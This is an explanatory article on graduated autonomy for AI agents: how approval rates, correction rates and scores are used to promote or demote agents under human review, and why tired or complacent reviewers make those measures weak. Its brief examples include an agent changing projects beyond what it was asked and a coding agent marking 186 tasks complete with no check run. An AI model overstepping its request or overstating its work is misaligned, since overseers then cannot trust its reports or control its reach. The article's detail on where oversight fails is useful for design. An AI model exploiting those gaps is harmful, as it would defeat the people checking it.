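# Graduated autonomy for AI systems based on human approval rates

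## What does it mean for an AI system to earn autonomy through approvals?

Graduated autonomy is a way of deciding how closely people should check the work of an AI system. At first, a person checks every output before it takes effect. If people approve enough of those outputs, the organisation lets the system act without asking first. If the record later worsens, the organisation brings the checks back. The idea applies mainly to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as changing a file or making a payment. Most published designs date from 2026, and few organisations have reported trying them.

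In a 2026 Internet-Draft (a technical proposal that anyone may submit and that has no standing as a standard), Sato compares an AI system that earns autonomy to a new employee. The employee starts with limited authority, gains more by working reliably and asking for guidance at the right moments, and loses some if performance slips. The comparison is limited because the software may be exactly the same program before and after it "earns" more freedom. The change is in the evidence people have and what they decide to do about it. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the evidence behind AI-written software, describes autonomy as something an agent "earns and can lose", which means that people grant it, and people or a rule they wrote take it away.

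### One refund, from proposal to rule

In a hypothetical example, a shop's customer-support system proposes refunds. Each review costs $2 of an employee's time, and each wrong refund costs $200.

A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid. The system looks up the order and the returns policy and drafts a full refund. Before any money moves, the draft goes to a reviewer, the person who approves, edits or rejects an output. She may approve it as it is, edit it because the policy covers only the lid, or reject it because the same customer had the same refund last week. Whatever she decides goes into the ledger, the stored record of outputs, human decisions and changes of trust level.

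A trust level defines which actions a system may take and what human review each requires. The shop has two levels. At the lower level, the system may only draft refunds, and a reviewer decides on each one before payment. At the higher level, the system pays refunds itself. A promotion moves the system to a level with less human review, and a demotion moves it to a level with more.

A rule connects the ledger to the trust level. The shop's rule covers a window, the set of recent outputs used to compute a rate, which here is the last 100 reviewed refunds. Suppose reviewers approved 90 of them unchanged, edited six and rejected four. The correction rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers edit or reject, is 10%. The approval rate, the share they approve, is 90% if only unchanged drafts count and 96% if edited ones count too. Two companies with identical ledgers could therefore report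 different approval rates, so every scheme needs a stated policy on edits. The shop counts only unchanged drafts as approved.

The shop most wants to know the error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not a reviewer noticed. Say that eight of the 100 drafts were wrong and reviewers edited or rejected six of them. The error rate is then 8%, and the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers edit or reject, is 75%. Reviewers approved the other two wrong drafts, and those refunds cost the shop $400. The other four corrections were to drafts that had nothing wrong with them. The ledger doesn't mark the two bad approvals as mistakes, so the approval rate and the error rate can diverge.

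Next the shop compares the approval rate with its bar. In its advice on working with agents, the software company GitLab recommends writing the bar down beforehand, as an acceptance or success rate over enough cases, so that the decision rests on a number rather than a feeling. If the shop has set its bar at 95%, a rate of 90% is too low for promotion. The system keeps drafting, and each new decision replaces the oldest one in the window. Some months later the rate reaches 97%, a manager signs the promotion, and it is recorded in the ledger.

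From then on, no one reviews most refunds, so the shop gets far fewer approvals to judge the system by, just when mistakes have become harder to see. The shop can replace some of that evidence with an audit sample, which is a set of outputs it picks at random for review after routine review has stopped. It can also insert seeded checks, cases with a known right answer that test a reviewer or a system. For example, it could insert a request to refund an order that it has already refunded. The right answer is to reject the request, so an approval counts against whoever gave it. If the audit sample contains too many wrong refunds, the shop demotes the system and a person reviews every draft again.

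### The alternatives

The shop could instead review every refund indefinitely, which would cost $2,000 a day at 1,000 refunds a day. One wrong refund costs as much as a hundred reviews, so the expense is easy to justify while the system errs often but harder to justify as errors become rare. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

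Review costs money, and people who receive too many requests also stop looking at them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, gives a hypothetical example of two safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The first reviewer reads each request carefully. The second, by about the three-hundredth harmless action, is primed to keep clicking "approve", and a malicious action late in the queue gets through. People who work with agents report something similar. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. This is a problem for graduated autonomy because the approvals that would justify less review may come from people who had already stopped reviewing.

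Another alternative is to fix permissions by type of action. The organisation decides once which actions need a person's approval, regardless of the system's record. IMDA's guidance recommends approval at significant checkpoints, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The shop might let the system pay any refund under $50 and require approval for the rest. Such a rule is simple to explain, and careless approvals can't loosen it. Sato objects that it never responds to experience, so an agent with 200 successful sessions holds the same credential (the digital document that states what a program may do) as one that started this morning. A system that has begun to go wrong also keeps its permissions.

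Organisations can combine several approaches to granting autonomy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would give agents standing permission for routine, easily reversed tasks, based partly on a good reputation. For high-stakes work, it would grant access only for the length of the task and, where appropriate, only with human approval. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a position paper about running a company with agents, requires human approval for refunds above a threshold, regardless of the trust an agent has gained elsewhere. Approval records then matter for the actions in between, which are common enough to build up a history and low-risk enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. GitLab goes further, saying that once a step meets the standard set for it, regular reviews should cover why its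 autonomy has not widened. Expecting autonomy to widen by default seems reasonable for small refunds but much less so for irreversible actions.

### Capability, permission and record

Discussions of autonomy often confuse what a system can do, what it is permitted to do, and how well it has done so far. In the shop, the system has the capability if it can work out the right refund and operate the payment software. It has permission if it may pay without asking. Its record consists of the decisions in the ledger.

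An AI system may be allowed to do much less than it is capable of. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, note that human organisations routinely work this way, since an employee who is able to do a task may still need a signature first. Their framework, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, rates capability and permission separately. Capability sets a ceiling, and the company then decides how much of it to allow by assessing risk. One system already in use finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could technically run the whole job from a single goal, but it works under supervision because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data further along. Another helps engineers interpret reports from oil fields. It could also carry out tasks, but the company restricts it to advice because actions on physical equipment are largely irreversible. The company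 set both permission levels by judging risk, without counting approvals.

The record differs from both. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for an agent's verifiable history and "trust" for the threshold that whoever delegates the task sets in a given context. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. The record can also lag behind capability. If the shop replaces its language model with a newer and better one, capability may rise overnight, but every decision in the ledger concerns the old model, and the shop has to decide for itself whether the permission should carry over.

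A well-defined permission can also fail to match what the person had in mind. A practitioner who spoke to Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. It had not necessarily broken any rule, because its permissions covered more than the request. A high approval rate would not have narrowed those permissions.

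### Five roles for the user

IMDA takes its levels of human involvement from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a design choice separate from capability. An agent that can only do sums might run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools might have to ask the user before each step. To show this, they keep the agent and the request the same (a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy) and vary only the user's role.

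An *operator* plans and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request. In the shop, an employee would handle the complaint and ask the system to find the returns policy. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over at any moment. The employee might settle the difficult complaints while the system drafts replies to the simple ones.

When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out most of the task, asking for expertise or preferences along the way. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over directly. The shop's system might ask how generous to be with a long-standing customer and then continue on its own. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot proceed, needs a password, or reaches an action serious enough to require consent. The shop's system would issue an ordinary refund immediately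 but wait for approval on an unusually large one. An *observer* can read the activity log but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

The name "approver" can mislead. The agent seldom asks for approval in this fourth role, so an employee who approves every refund before payment is not an approver in this sense. Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls for the operator level, and IMDA likewise puts review of every action at its lowest level. When the shop promotes its agent, people therefore approve fewer of its actions, even though their earlier approvals justified the promotion.

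The five roles define levels of autonomy but not the conditions for moving a system between them. Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning a level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without human involvement. If the agent misses a target success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. They also suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and issue a new certificate when its tools or surroundings change. Neither proposal uses the approvals that people give in their daily work. Weber and Taneja (2026) start from this gap in *The Digital Apprentice*. They argue that existing taxonomies define the levels but leave open what evidence justifies an increase in autonomy, who must authorise it and how an organisation detects that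 it should withdraw the increase.

### One record per task

Suppose the shop's system also handles account deletions, and a customer writes that the shop charged her twice and that she wants her account closed. The system drafts a refund of the second charge and a deletion of the account. Reviewers have approved all of its last 100 drafts for refunds like this one. It has drafted only three deletions, and reviewers rejected two of them because the customers had only asked to leave the mailing list.

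A single record for the whole system would show 101 approvals out of 103, or about 98%. Because the many approved refunds outweigh the few deletions, the system would clear the shop's bar of 95% and could delete accounts on its own, even though most of its attempted deletions so far had been mistakes. With separate records, the system would sensibly pay the refund itself and send the deletion to a person.

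The stakes also differ. A wrong refund costs the shop $200, which it may recover, but a deleted account and its order history may be gone for good. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter limits on tasks whose effects can't be undone. Many practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant it other access, and some would never allow it. A good record on deletions might eventually justify less review, but the shop would want far more evidence than it wanted for refunds, or might decide that no record is enough.

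For these reasons, Larsen and Moghaddam assign trust to individual skills rather than to whole agents. Their sales agent may assess a potential customer without prior review, but on the same call it may only draft a contract negotiation, not carry it out. Weber and Taneja also set autonomy separately for each skill, and *Soei* grants it by class of task. This leaves open how finely to divide the work. "Refunds" could be too broad if the system handles double charges well and damage claims badly. But if the shop splits its 100 refunds into ten kinds, it has an average of ten decisions about each, and ten approvals are weak evidence for letting a system spend money unsupervised.

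## How do current designs define trust levels and the rules for moving between them?

Five recent designs give rules an organisation could use to promote and demote an AI agent. They come from two people at a company called Pheo, a security association, Amazon's cloud-computing business, one person's proposal for an internet standard, and a software project for managing groups of computers. The designs differ most in how much weight they give a reviewer's approval.

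### A correction rate that must keep falling

The Digital Apprentice, a design by Weber and Taneja of Pheo, gives each skill its own trust level. Each skill starts at Pre-L0, where the agent watches people work and produces nothing. At L0 the agent writes drafts in isolation and a person reviews all of them. At L1 the drafts go forward for execution only after a person approves them. At L2 the agent acts by itself under monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions. The shop's lower level is roughly L1 and its higher level is L2.

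The move from watching to drafting needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate. Weber and Taneja divide a skill's outputs into windows of equal size that don't overlap. They set c(x) to 1 if output x required a human correction and to 0 if it didn't. The correction rate of a window W is then the average of these values:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

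Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window and the sum runs over all of them. They don't specify whether a rejection counts as a correction, though it would be strange if it didn't. For promotion on the evidence of the current window, Wₜ, a skill has to meet these conditions:

- C1: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃). The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed bar, τ.
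- Q1: a set share of the outputs in the window reach a set quality score. This applies only if the organisation has a validated program for scoring quality.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records that they did.

A skill is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit, or if the system's measure of how unfamiliar its inputs are gets too high. To regain its level, the skill must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation.

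C1 can keep a system under full review even if its drafts never need correcting. Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 refund drafts, and reviewers correct 10, 7, 5 and 3 drafts in the first four. The correction rate in the fourth window is 3%, down from 10% three windows earlier, so the system passes C1. If the bar in C2 is 5%, it passes that too, and a manager may promote it. Now suppose another shop's system needed no corrections in any of its four windows. It passes C2 but fails C1 because its correction rate hasn't fallen, and more flawless work can't help because the rate can't go below zero.

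A skill that stops needing corrections can move up only for a short period. If reviewers correct 6, 5 and 4 drafts in the first three windows and none after that, the fourth, fifth and sixth windows all pass C1. The seventh fails because it has no fewer corrections than the fourth, three windows earlier. If the manager hasn't signed by then, the skill is no longer eligible, even though its performance hasn't declined.

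C1 also holds back skills that are steady and nearly perfect. Suppose reviewers correct 2% of drafts on average, with no trend, and each correction is independent of the others. A window of 100 drafts then passes C1 by luck about 40% of the time. At a steady 0.5%, the chance falls to about 27%, so better steady skills take longer to pass on average.

C1 makes more sense given how the Digital Apprentice learns. The system stores each correction and uses it to steer later outputs, within hours and without changing the underlying model. A falling correction rate suggests this learning is working, but an agent may already be good at a skill when it starts. Changing "lower than" to "no higher than" in C1 would allow the flawless skill to be promoted. The organisation could also drop C1 and rely on C2. That would be fairer to steady skills, but it would also promote some skills whose correction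 rates were rising but still below C2's limit.

Weber and Taneja give only one number for these rules, the gap of three windows. An organisation would have to choose the window size and the thresholds for promotion and demotion. It would also have to decide how to measure corrections at L2, where people see only exceptions. If nobody looks at most outputs, the correction rate falls even when the error rate doesn't, and the demotion rule may never apply. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can come from a reviewer who has stopped checking, and recommend monitoring reviewers with seeded checks.

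Weber and Taneja ran a pilot that tested the quality of outputs, not promotion decisions. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only look up passages in its source material, and 0.957 when it also had a structured description of the professional's methods. The average fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and a different way of combining candidate answers brought it back to 0.957. All these scores came before any human validation. Weber and Taneja report no correction rates or promotions, and they present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism.

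### Minimum time and signatures

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, adds conditions that have little to do with reviewers' decisions. Its *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) uses job titles for its levels. An Intern can read data and report on it. A Junior recommends actions, and a person approves each one before it happens. A Senior acts and then notifies people. A Principal acts freely within an approved domain and refers only unusual cases to people. The Alliance lists refunds within set limits as work for a Senior, so the shop's promotion would be from Junior to Senior.

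An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before it can move up. It must also pass five gates:

- Performance: accuracy above 95% to become a Senior and above 99% to become a Principal. The agent must also be available for use at least 99% of the time, and more at the higher levels.
- Security: a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit for every promotion. Testers also attempt to break in before the agent becomes a Senior, and adversarial testing comes before it becomes a Principal.
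- Business value: a measurable benefit, with a calculation of the return on investment for the two higher levels.
- Incident record: no critical incidents at the current level.
- Governance: signatures from the technical owner and the business owner. The security team must also sign for a Senior, and a risk committee for a Principal.

For the Junior level, the Alliance requires a "recommendation acceptance rate" above 95%, but its performance gate calls the same measure accuracy. Suppose reviewers approve 97 of the shop's 100 drafts and correct the other three, all of which were wrong. If three of the approved drafts were also wrong, the acceptance rate is 97% but the accuracy is only 94%, so the system would pass on the first measure and fail on the second. The 99% bar for a Principal has to mean accuracy, since a Senior no longer waits for anyone to accept its actions, but the Alliance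 doesn't explain who would check those actions.

The framework's article also sets no minimum number of reviewed recommendations. A Junior that made one recommendation in four weeks, and had it accepted, would have an acceptance rate of 100%. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, which the Alliance released for open peer review in June 2026, keeps the same four levels.

The rules for demotion are less detailed. A Principal loses its level automatically after any significant incident. For the other levels, the Alliance asks that agents fall back to lower autonomy when there are problems, but doesn't define what counts as a problem. A separate web page, *Agentic Trust*, has a stricter rule that sends an agent at any level back to Intern after a critical incident, but this rule isn't in the Alliance's article.

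The Cloud Security Alliance describes one case of the framework in use. An unnamed healthcare IT team had a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many permissions. The team then started a new agent as an Intern and promoted it to Junior after two weeks. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changing them. The account doesn't give the number of recommendations or an error rate, and it ends before the agent acts without approval, so it can't show whether a high acceptance rate predicted good behaviour later.

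### Approvals as one part of a score

Reviewers' decisions matter much less in a pattern from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a trust score from 0 to 100, calculated over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. Consistency means that the agent uses its tools in much the same way as before, and compliance includes whether it gave its reasoning before it acted.

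The score places the agent in one of four bands:

- 0 to 40: the agent can only read and list data.
- 41 to 70: it can also write data, and a person approves high-risk actions.
- 71 to 90: it can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review.
- 91 to 100: it has full access, and people audit its actions afterwards.

Every agent starts in the lowest band, regardless of its test results. To move up, it must score at least five points above the next band's floor for the whole window. It moves down if its score falls to the floor of its current band. The third band's floor is 71, so an agent needs a score of 76 to enter that band and drops out at 71.

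Because the total score is an average, an agent that scores zero on safety and 100 on everything else still gets 80, well inside the third band. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that scores below it, whatever its total. AWS also demotes an agent after detecting an injection, which is a hostile instruction hidden in the material the agent reads.

People's decisions affect the total mainly through the safety score. The share of proposed actions that operators reject caps this score, so an agent with 30% of its proposals rejected can score at most 70 for safety. This affects the total surprisingly little. If the agent were perfect in every other way, it would still score 94 overall, enough to stay in the top band. Rejections alone would lower its total to 91, the bottom of that band, only if they reached 45%. An agent with that many rejections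 would probably lose points for accuracy too, and it might fall below the separate minimum safety score first. AWS gives no value for that minimum, so an organisation that copied the pattern would need to choose one carefully.

AWS recommends promoting agents slowly but measures the pace only in actions. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop's system would complete 50 actions in little more than an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance sets a minimum time but no minimum number of outputs. AWS doesn't mention requiring a human signature for promotion. When an agent's score qualifies, the software removes the policy that had blocked its actions. A gateway outside the agent enforces the bands and hides the tools the agent may not use. AWS reports no results from using the pattern.

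Five scores also appear in the Internet-Draft that compares an agent to a new employee. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, does calculate an average of them, but forbids using it alone for any automatic change of authority. His reason is that agents with the same average can need different treatment. One may finish its tasks but be overconfident, while another knows its limits but often has to undo its work. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5:

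- Self-assessment compares the agent's stated confidence with whether the control software then permits the action.
- Judgment measures whether the agent asks people for help at the right moments.
- Effectiveness is based on the share of sessions in which it reaches its stated goal.
- Precision falls when the agent has to undo its own actions.
- Adaptability measures whether it changes its approach after a refusal.

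The control software can recommend more authority when all five scores, each measured over at least 20 sessions, reach thresholds set by the organisation. No score may be declining, and the agent must have had no strongly negative event in the last 30 days. Each recommendation is to raise the ceiling on the agent's authority by one step, up to a maximum of three, and a person must approve it. In the first version of the draft, from May 2026, Sato says that no organisation may switch off the approval requirement.

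Ordinary approvals count for very little in this design. If a policy requires a person to review an action, the decision doesn't affect the judgment score. The score changes when the agent chooses to ask. Suppose the shop's system is unsure about a refund and asks a reviewer, who blocks it because the customer has already been refunded. An approval rate would count that decision against the system, but Sato counts it strongly in the system's favour because it was right to ask. If the reviewer approves the request in under 30 seconds, the score falls slightly, because the question was probably trivial.

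None of the five scores directly measures whether an action was right. If the shop's system confidently pays a wrong refund, the control software may permit the payment and the session may end with its goal achieved. If no one notices the mistake and reverses it, all the scores that depend on this session will stay the same or improve.

The 20-session minimum is also ambiguous. The draft defines each score's count as the number of sessions that contributed to it. In an illustrative example in the first version, Sato describes a booking agent that qualifies for promotion after 30 sessions with a judgment score of 0.88, though it asked for help only three times. If only the sessions where it asked for help contribute to the judgment score, the agent is 17 sessions short of the minimum and should not qualify.

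Under the first version's rules, an organisation can automate only the least urgent reductions in authority. More urgent ones, including those after a strongly negative event, always wait for a person's approval. That seems backwards when an agent is actively causing harm, although the organisation could still stop it by other means.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lists the first version of Sato's Internet-Draft in its tracker without a stream, which means that no part of the organisation had taken it up. Sato revised the draft on 5 September 2026, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless he replaces it.

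### Grading the work separately from approving it

In AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, written for agents that help run Kubernetes clusters (groups of computers that share work), an agent's level depends only on later grading of its diagnoses, not on whether people approve its requests. In the main example, an agent notices that a cluster has run out of capacity and proposes adding machines. An engineer on call at two in the morning might approve because the shortage is real, even though the agent has misunderstood its cause. On Monday, a senior engineer reviews the same request and grades the diagnosis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

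AIP calculates accuracy over the last 50 verdicts, with a partly correct diagnosis counting as half. In the example, the agent's first ten diagnoses include seven correct, two partly correct and one incorrect, which makes its accuracy 80%. To rise, an agent needs enough accuracy and enough completed actions. The default levels are as follows:

- Observer: the agent submits requests for grading, and nothing happens to the cluster.
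- Advisor: at least 70% accuracy. A person approves every action.
- Supervised: at least 85% accuracy and 20 actions. A person still approves every action.
- Trusted: at least 92% accuracy and 50 actions. Software approves each action if it meets a safety policy.
- Autonomous: at least 97% accuracy and 100 actions. The approval rule is the same as for Trusted.

The five named levels give the agent only three different amounts of freedom. Moving from Advisor to Supervised, or from Trusted to Autonomous, changes the agent's record but not what people review, so neither move is a promotion by the definition used for the shop.

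The software promotes agents automatically, but an administrator sets a ceiling for each resource. In the example, the agent earns the Trusted level within six months but still needs approval for every change, because the ceiling on that resource is Supervised. The administrator then reviews the agent's history and raises the ceiling. A person therefore makes the important decision by setting the ceiling, but doesn't have to approve each later promotion under it.

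In AIP, an agent loses its level if its accuracy falls more than two percentage points below the level's minimum, but AIP's own example doesn't follow this rule. In the example, a new model causes a Trusted agent's recent accuracy to fall from 93% to 82%, and the agent is demoted to Supervised on the grounds that 82% is below the limit for Supervised. Under the rule, the agent should have lost Trusted as soon as its accuracy fell below 90%, and it should have dropped to Advisor. The mistake has no practical effect here because both levels require approval, but it would matter to someone who wrote software from the example.

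Similarly, the default promotion rules set no minimum number of verdicts. In the example, the agent needs ten before it can leave Observer, but under the default settings alone, one correct diagnosis would be enough.

If nobody grades an Observer's request within seven days, it expires and counts neither for nor against the agent, so a reviewer's absence doesn't damage the record. But reviewers can change the result by choosing what to grade. If they grade the simple cases and let the confusing ones expire, the accuracy figure covers only the simple cases. If engineers stop grading an agent once it is Trusted, its last 50 verdicts stay the same, and its accuracy can't fall however badly it performs.

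### How the designs compare

| Design | Unit rated | Levels | Evidence for promotion | Who authorises promotion | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Skill | Four: Pre-L0, L0, L1, L2 | Correction rate that is low and lower than three windows earlier; quality score if available | A person, each time | Correction rate above a limit, or inputs too unfamiliar |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agent | Four: Intern, Junior, Senior, Principal | Minimum time, acceptance or accuracy, security tests, business value, clean incident record | Two or more owners and teams, depending on the level | Significant incident for a Principal; less clearly defined for the others |
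| AWS | Agent | Four score bands | Weighted score over 50 actions | No human signature mentioned | Score at the band's floor, safety below its own floor, or a detected injection |
| Sato | Agent | Authority ceiling from 1 to 3 | Five separate scores, each over at least 20 sessions | A person, each time | Low score, strongly negative event or decay through disuse; often needs a person's approval |
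| AIP | Agent, with a ceiling for each resource | Five names, three amounts of freedom | Accuracy over the last 50 verdicts, plus completed actions | Software, under an administrator's ceiling | Accuracy more than two points below the level's minimum |

All five designs make it harder to gain autonomy than to lose it. Four start a new agent with permission only to watch, read or submit work for grading, while Sato advises a cautious starting level. Most require a person to sign off on a promotion but let software carry out a demotion. This makes sense for the shop, where an extra review costs far less than a wrong refund. The sign-off is useful only if the manager looks at something beyond the score, such as whether the reviewers were rushed that month.

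Only Weber and Taneja's design keeps a separate record for each skill. The other four mainly rate whole agents, so the shop agent's good record on refunds could count towards permission to delete accounts. In the AWS pattern, for example, an agent in the top band has full access even if nearly all of its last 50 actions were refunds. AIP limits this risk by allowing a lower ceiling for a sensitive resource, and Sato recommends separate records for different types of work.

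The designs differ most in how they would use the shop's approvals. Before the shop promoted its system, reviewers had approved 97 of the last 100 drafts unchanged. Weber and Taneja would treat that as the main evidence, and the system would qualify if the correction rate had been above 3% three windows earlier and the threshold allowed 3%. The 97% approval rate would meet the Cloud Security Alliance's acceptance threshold, but the shop would still need four weeks of use, security tests and several signatures. Under the AWS pattern, the cap on safety would take less than one point off the total score, even if reviewers had rejected the other three drafts. Sato would exclude these approvals when measuring judgment, because the shop's policy required them. Under AIP, they would not count at all until someone graded the drafts.

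Promotion can also depend on checks of the work itself. *Soei* proposes that a coding agent should hand back work without step-by-step approval only if each of its claims is either supported by independent evidence, such as a test run after the last edit, or flagged by the system as unverified. In 45 of the developers' own working sessions, the agent marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code, and 186 of them had no such check in between. A reviewer who relied on the agent's word would have approved those 186 anyway. However, the sessions came from one developer, and the prototype recorded that a check had run but not whether it passed. The proposed rules for autonomy have not been tested.

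None of the five designs has published data on what happened after a promotion. The healthcare team's experience is the only reported use, and it covers a period when people still approved every action. Sato describes the numbers in his example as illustrative, and AIP gives a worked example without measured results. An organisation adopting one of these designs would therefore have to test whether agents that meet the promotion criteria make fewer mistakes after promotion than agents that don't.

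## What does an approval rate measure?

An approval rate depends on how good a system's outputs are and on how closely reviewers check them. Suppose a share e of the outputs are wrong. Reviewers edit or reject a share d of the wrong outputs, so d is the catch rate. They also edit or reject a share f of the correct outputs by mistake. If only unchanged outputs count as approvals, then:

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

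Reviewers rightly approve a share (1 − e)(1 − f) of all outputs and wrongly approve a share e(1 − d).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refund drafts at the shop are wrong, an error rate of 10%. While the reviewers are fresh, they catch 90% of the wrong drafts and needlessly correct 2% of the others. They approve 882 correct drafts and 10 wrong ones, an approval rate of 89.2%. Some months later, the same reviewers are tired. They catch 30% of the wrong drafts and, because they change so little, needlessly correct only 0.5% of the others. They now approve about 896 correct drafts and 70 wrong ones, for a rate of 96.6%.

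The system has not improved, and it meets the shop's 95% threshold only because the reviewers got tired. The wrong refunds they miss now cost $14,000 per 1,000 drafts, up from $2,000, while the reviews still cost $2,000.

Tired reviewers also make it harder to tell good systems from bad ones by their approval rates. A system that is wrong 4% of the time gets a 94.5% approval rate from the fresh reviewers and fails, while a system that is wrong 15% of the time passes with the tired ones. When the error rate rises by one percentage point, the approval rate falls by d − f points, which is 0.88 for the fresh reviewers and about 0.3 for the tired ones. If reviewers corrected right and wrong drafts equally often, the approval rate would be the same whatever the error rate.

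A correction rate is just as ambiguous. Even if reviewers never correct a draft needlessly, a rate of 3% could mean that 3% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch them all, or that 30% are wrong and reviewers catch one in ten. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks for this reason.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automated and decision-support systems. They found that people become complacent when they do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also describes automation bias, in which people using an imperfect aid overlook problems it didn't flag or follow its wrong advice. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training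 and instructions don't prevent it. A training day is therefore unlikely to fix the problem if the shop's reviewers check refunds between phone calls.

Attention also suffers when mistakes are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in cluttered images and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

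This is awkward for graduated autonomy, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to find as a system improves. The error rate and the catch rate may fall together, both of which raise the approval rate. The damage may be small while errors stay rare. If 1% of the shop's drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those, only three wrong refunds per 1,000 drafts get through. The greater danger is that the system gets worse later, after its reviewers have stopped expecting mistakes.

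A single catch rate for all mistakes could also hide a difference between common mistakes and rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop's reviewers might likewise be good at noticing refunds for the wrong amount, which they see every day, and still miss the one refund in a thousand that goes to a stolen account.

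Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and that they caught many of their mistakes when allowed to correct their last response. An hour's delay before each payment might therefore help a reviewer who approves a refund and immediately regrets it, but it wouldn't help one who never read the draft. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which would be harder to correct afterward than a hasty answer.

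*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe tried with different colleagues, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and giving people feedback on them, but it also led people to report more targets that weren't there. In the shop, this remedy would raise f as well as d, so reviewers would catch more wrong refunds but also hold up more correct ones.

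In all these experiments, people looked for an object in a picture. Judging a refund means checking a policy and an order history, so the same percentages may not apply. Studies of people who review AI output are closer to the shop's situation.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers could approve a change, request a revision or only comment. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

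Several checks suggest that the reviewers had changed. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's in the same projects. By June they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often, so they hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone.

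Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because people whose approval rates rose most also tended to comment less. But better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers comment on faults. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This could mean that reviewers had longer queues, as nobody measured how long they spent reading.

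Reviewers also differed a good deal from one another. Although 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. Among those with at least ten reviews, 52 people never approved anything and five approved everything. An agent's approval rate could therefore change a lot if different people reviewed the same code.

An experiment can measure the catch rate directly, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. During each session, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt, which asks the user to allow an action, with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. If the shop's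 reviewers had the same catch rate, and f stayed at 0.5%, a system that was wrong 10% of the time would have an approval rate of about 98%.

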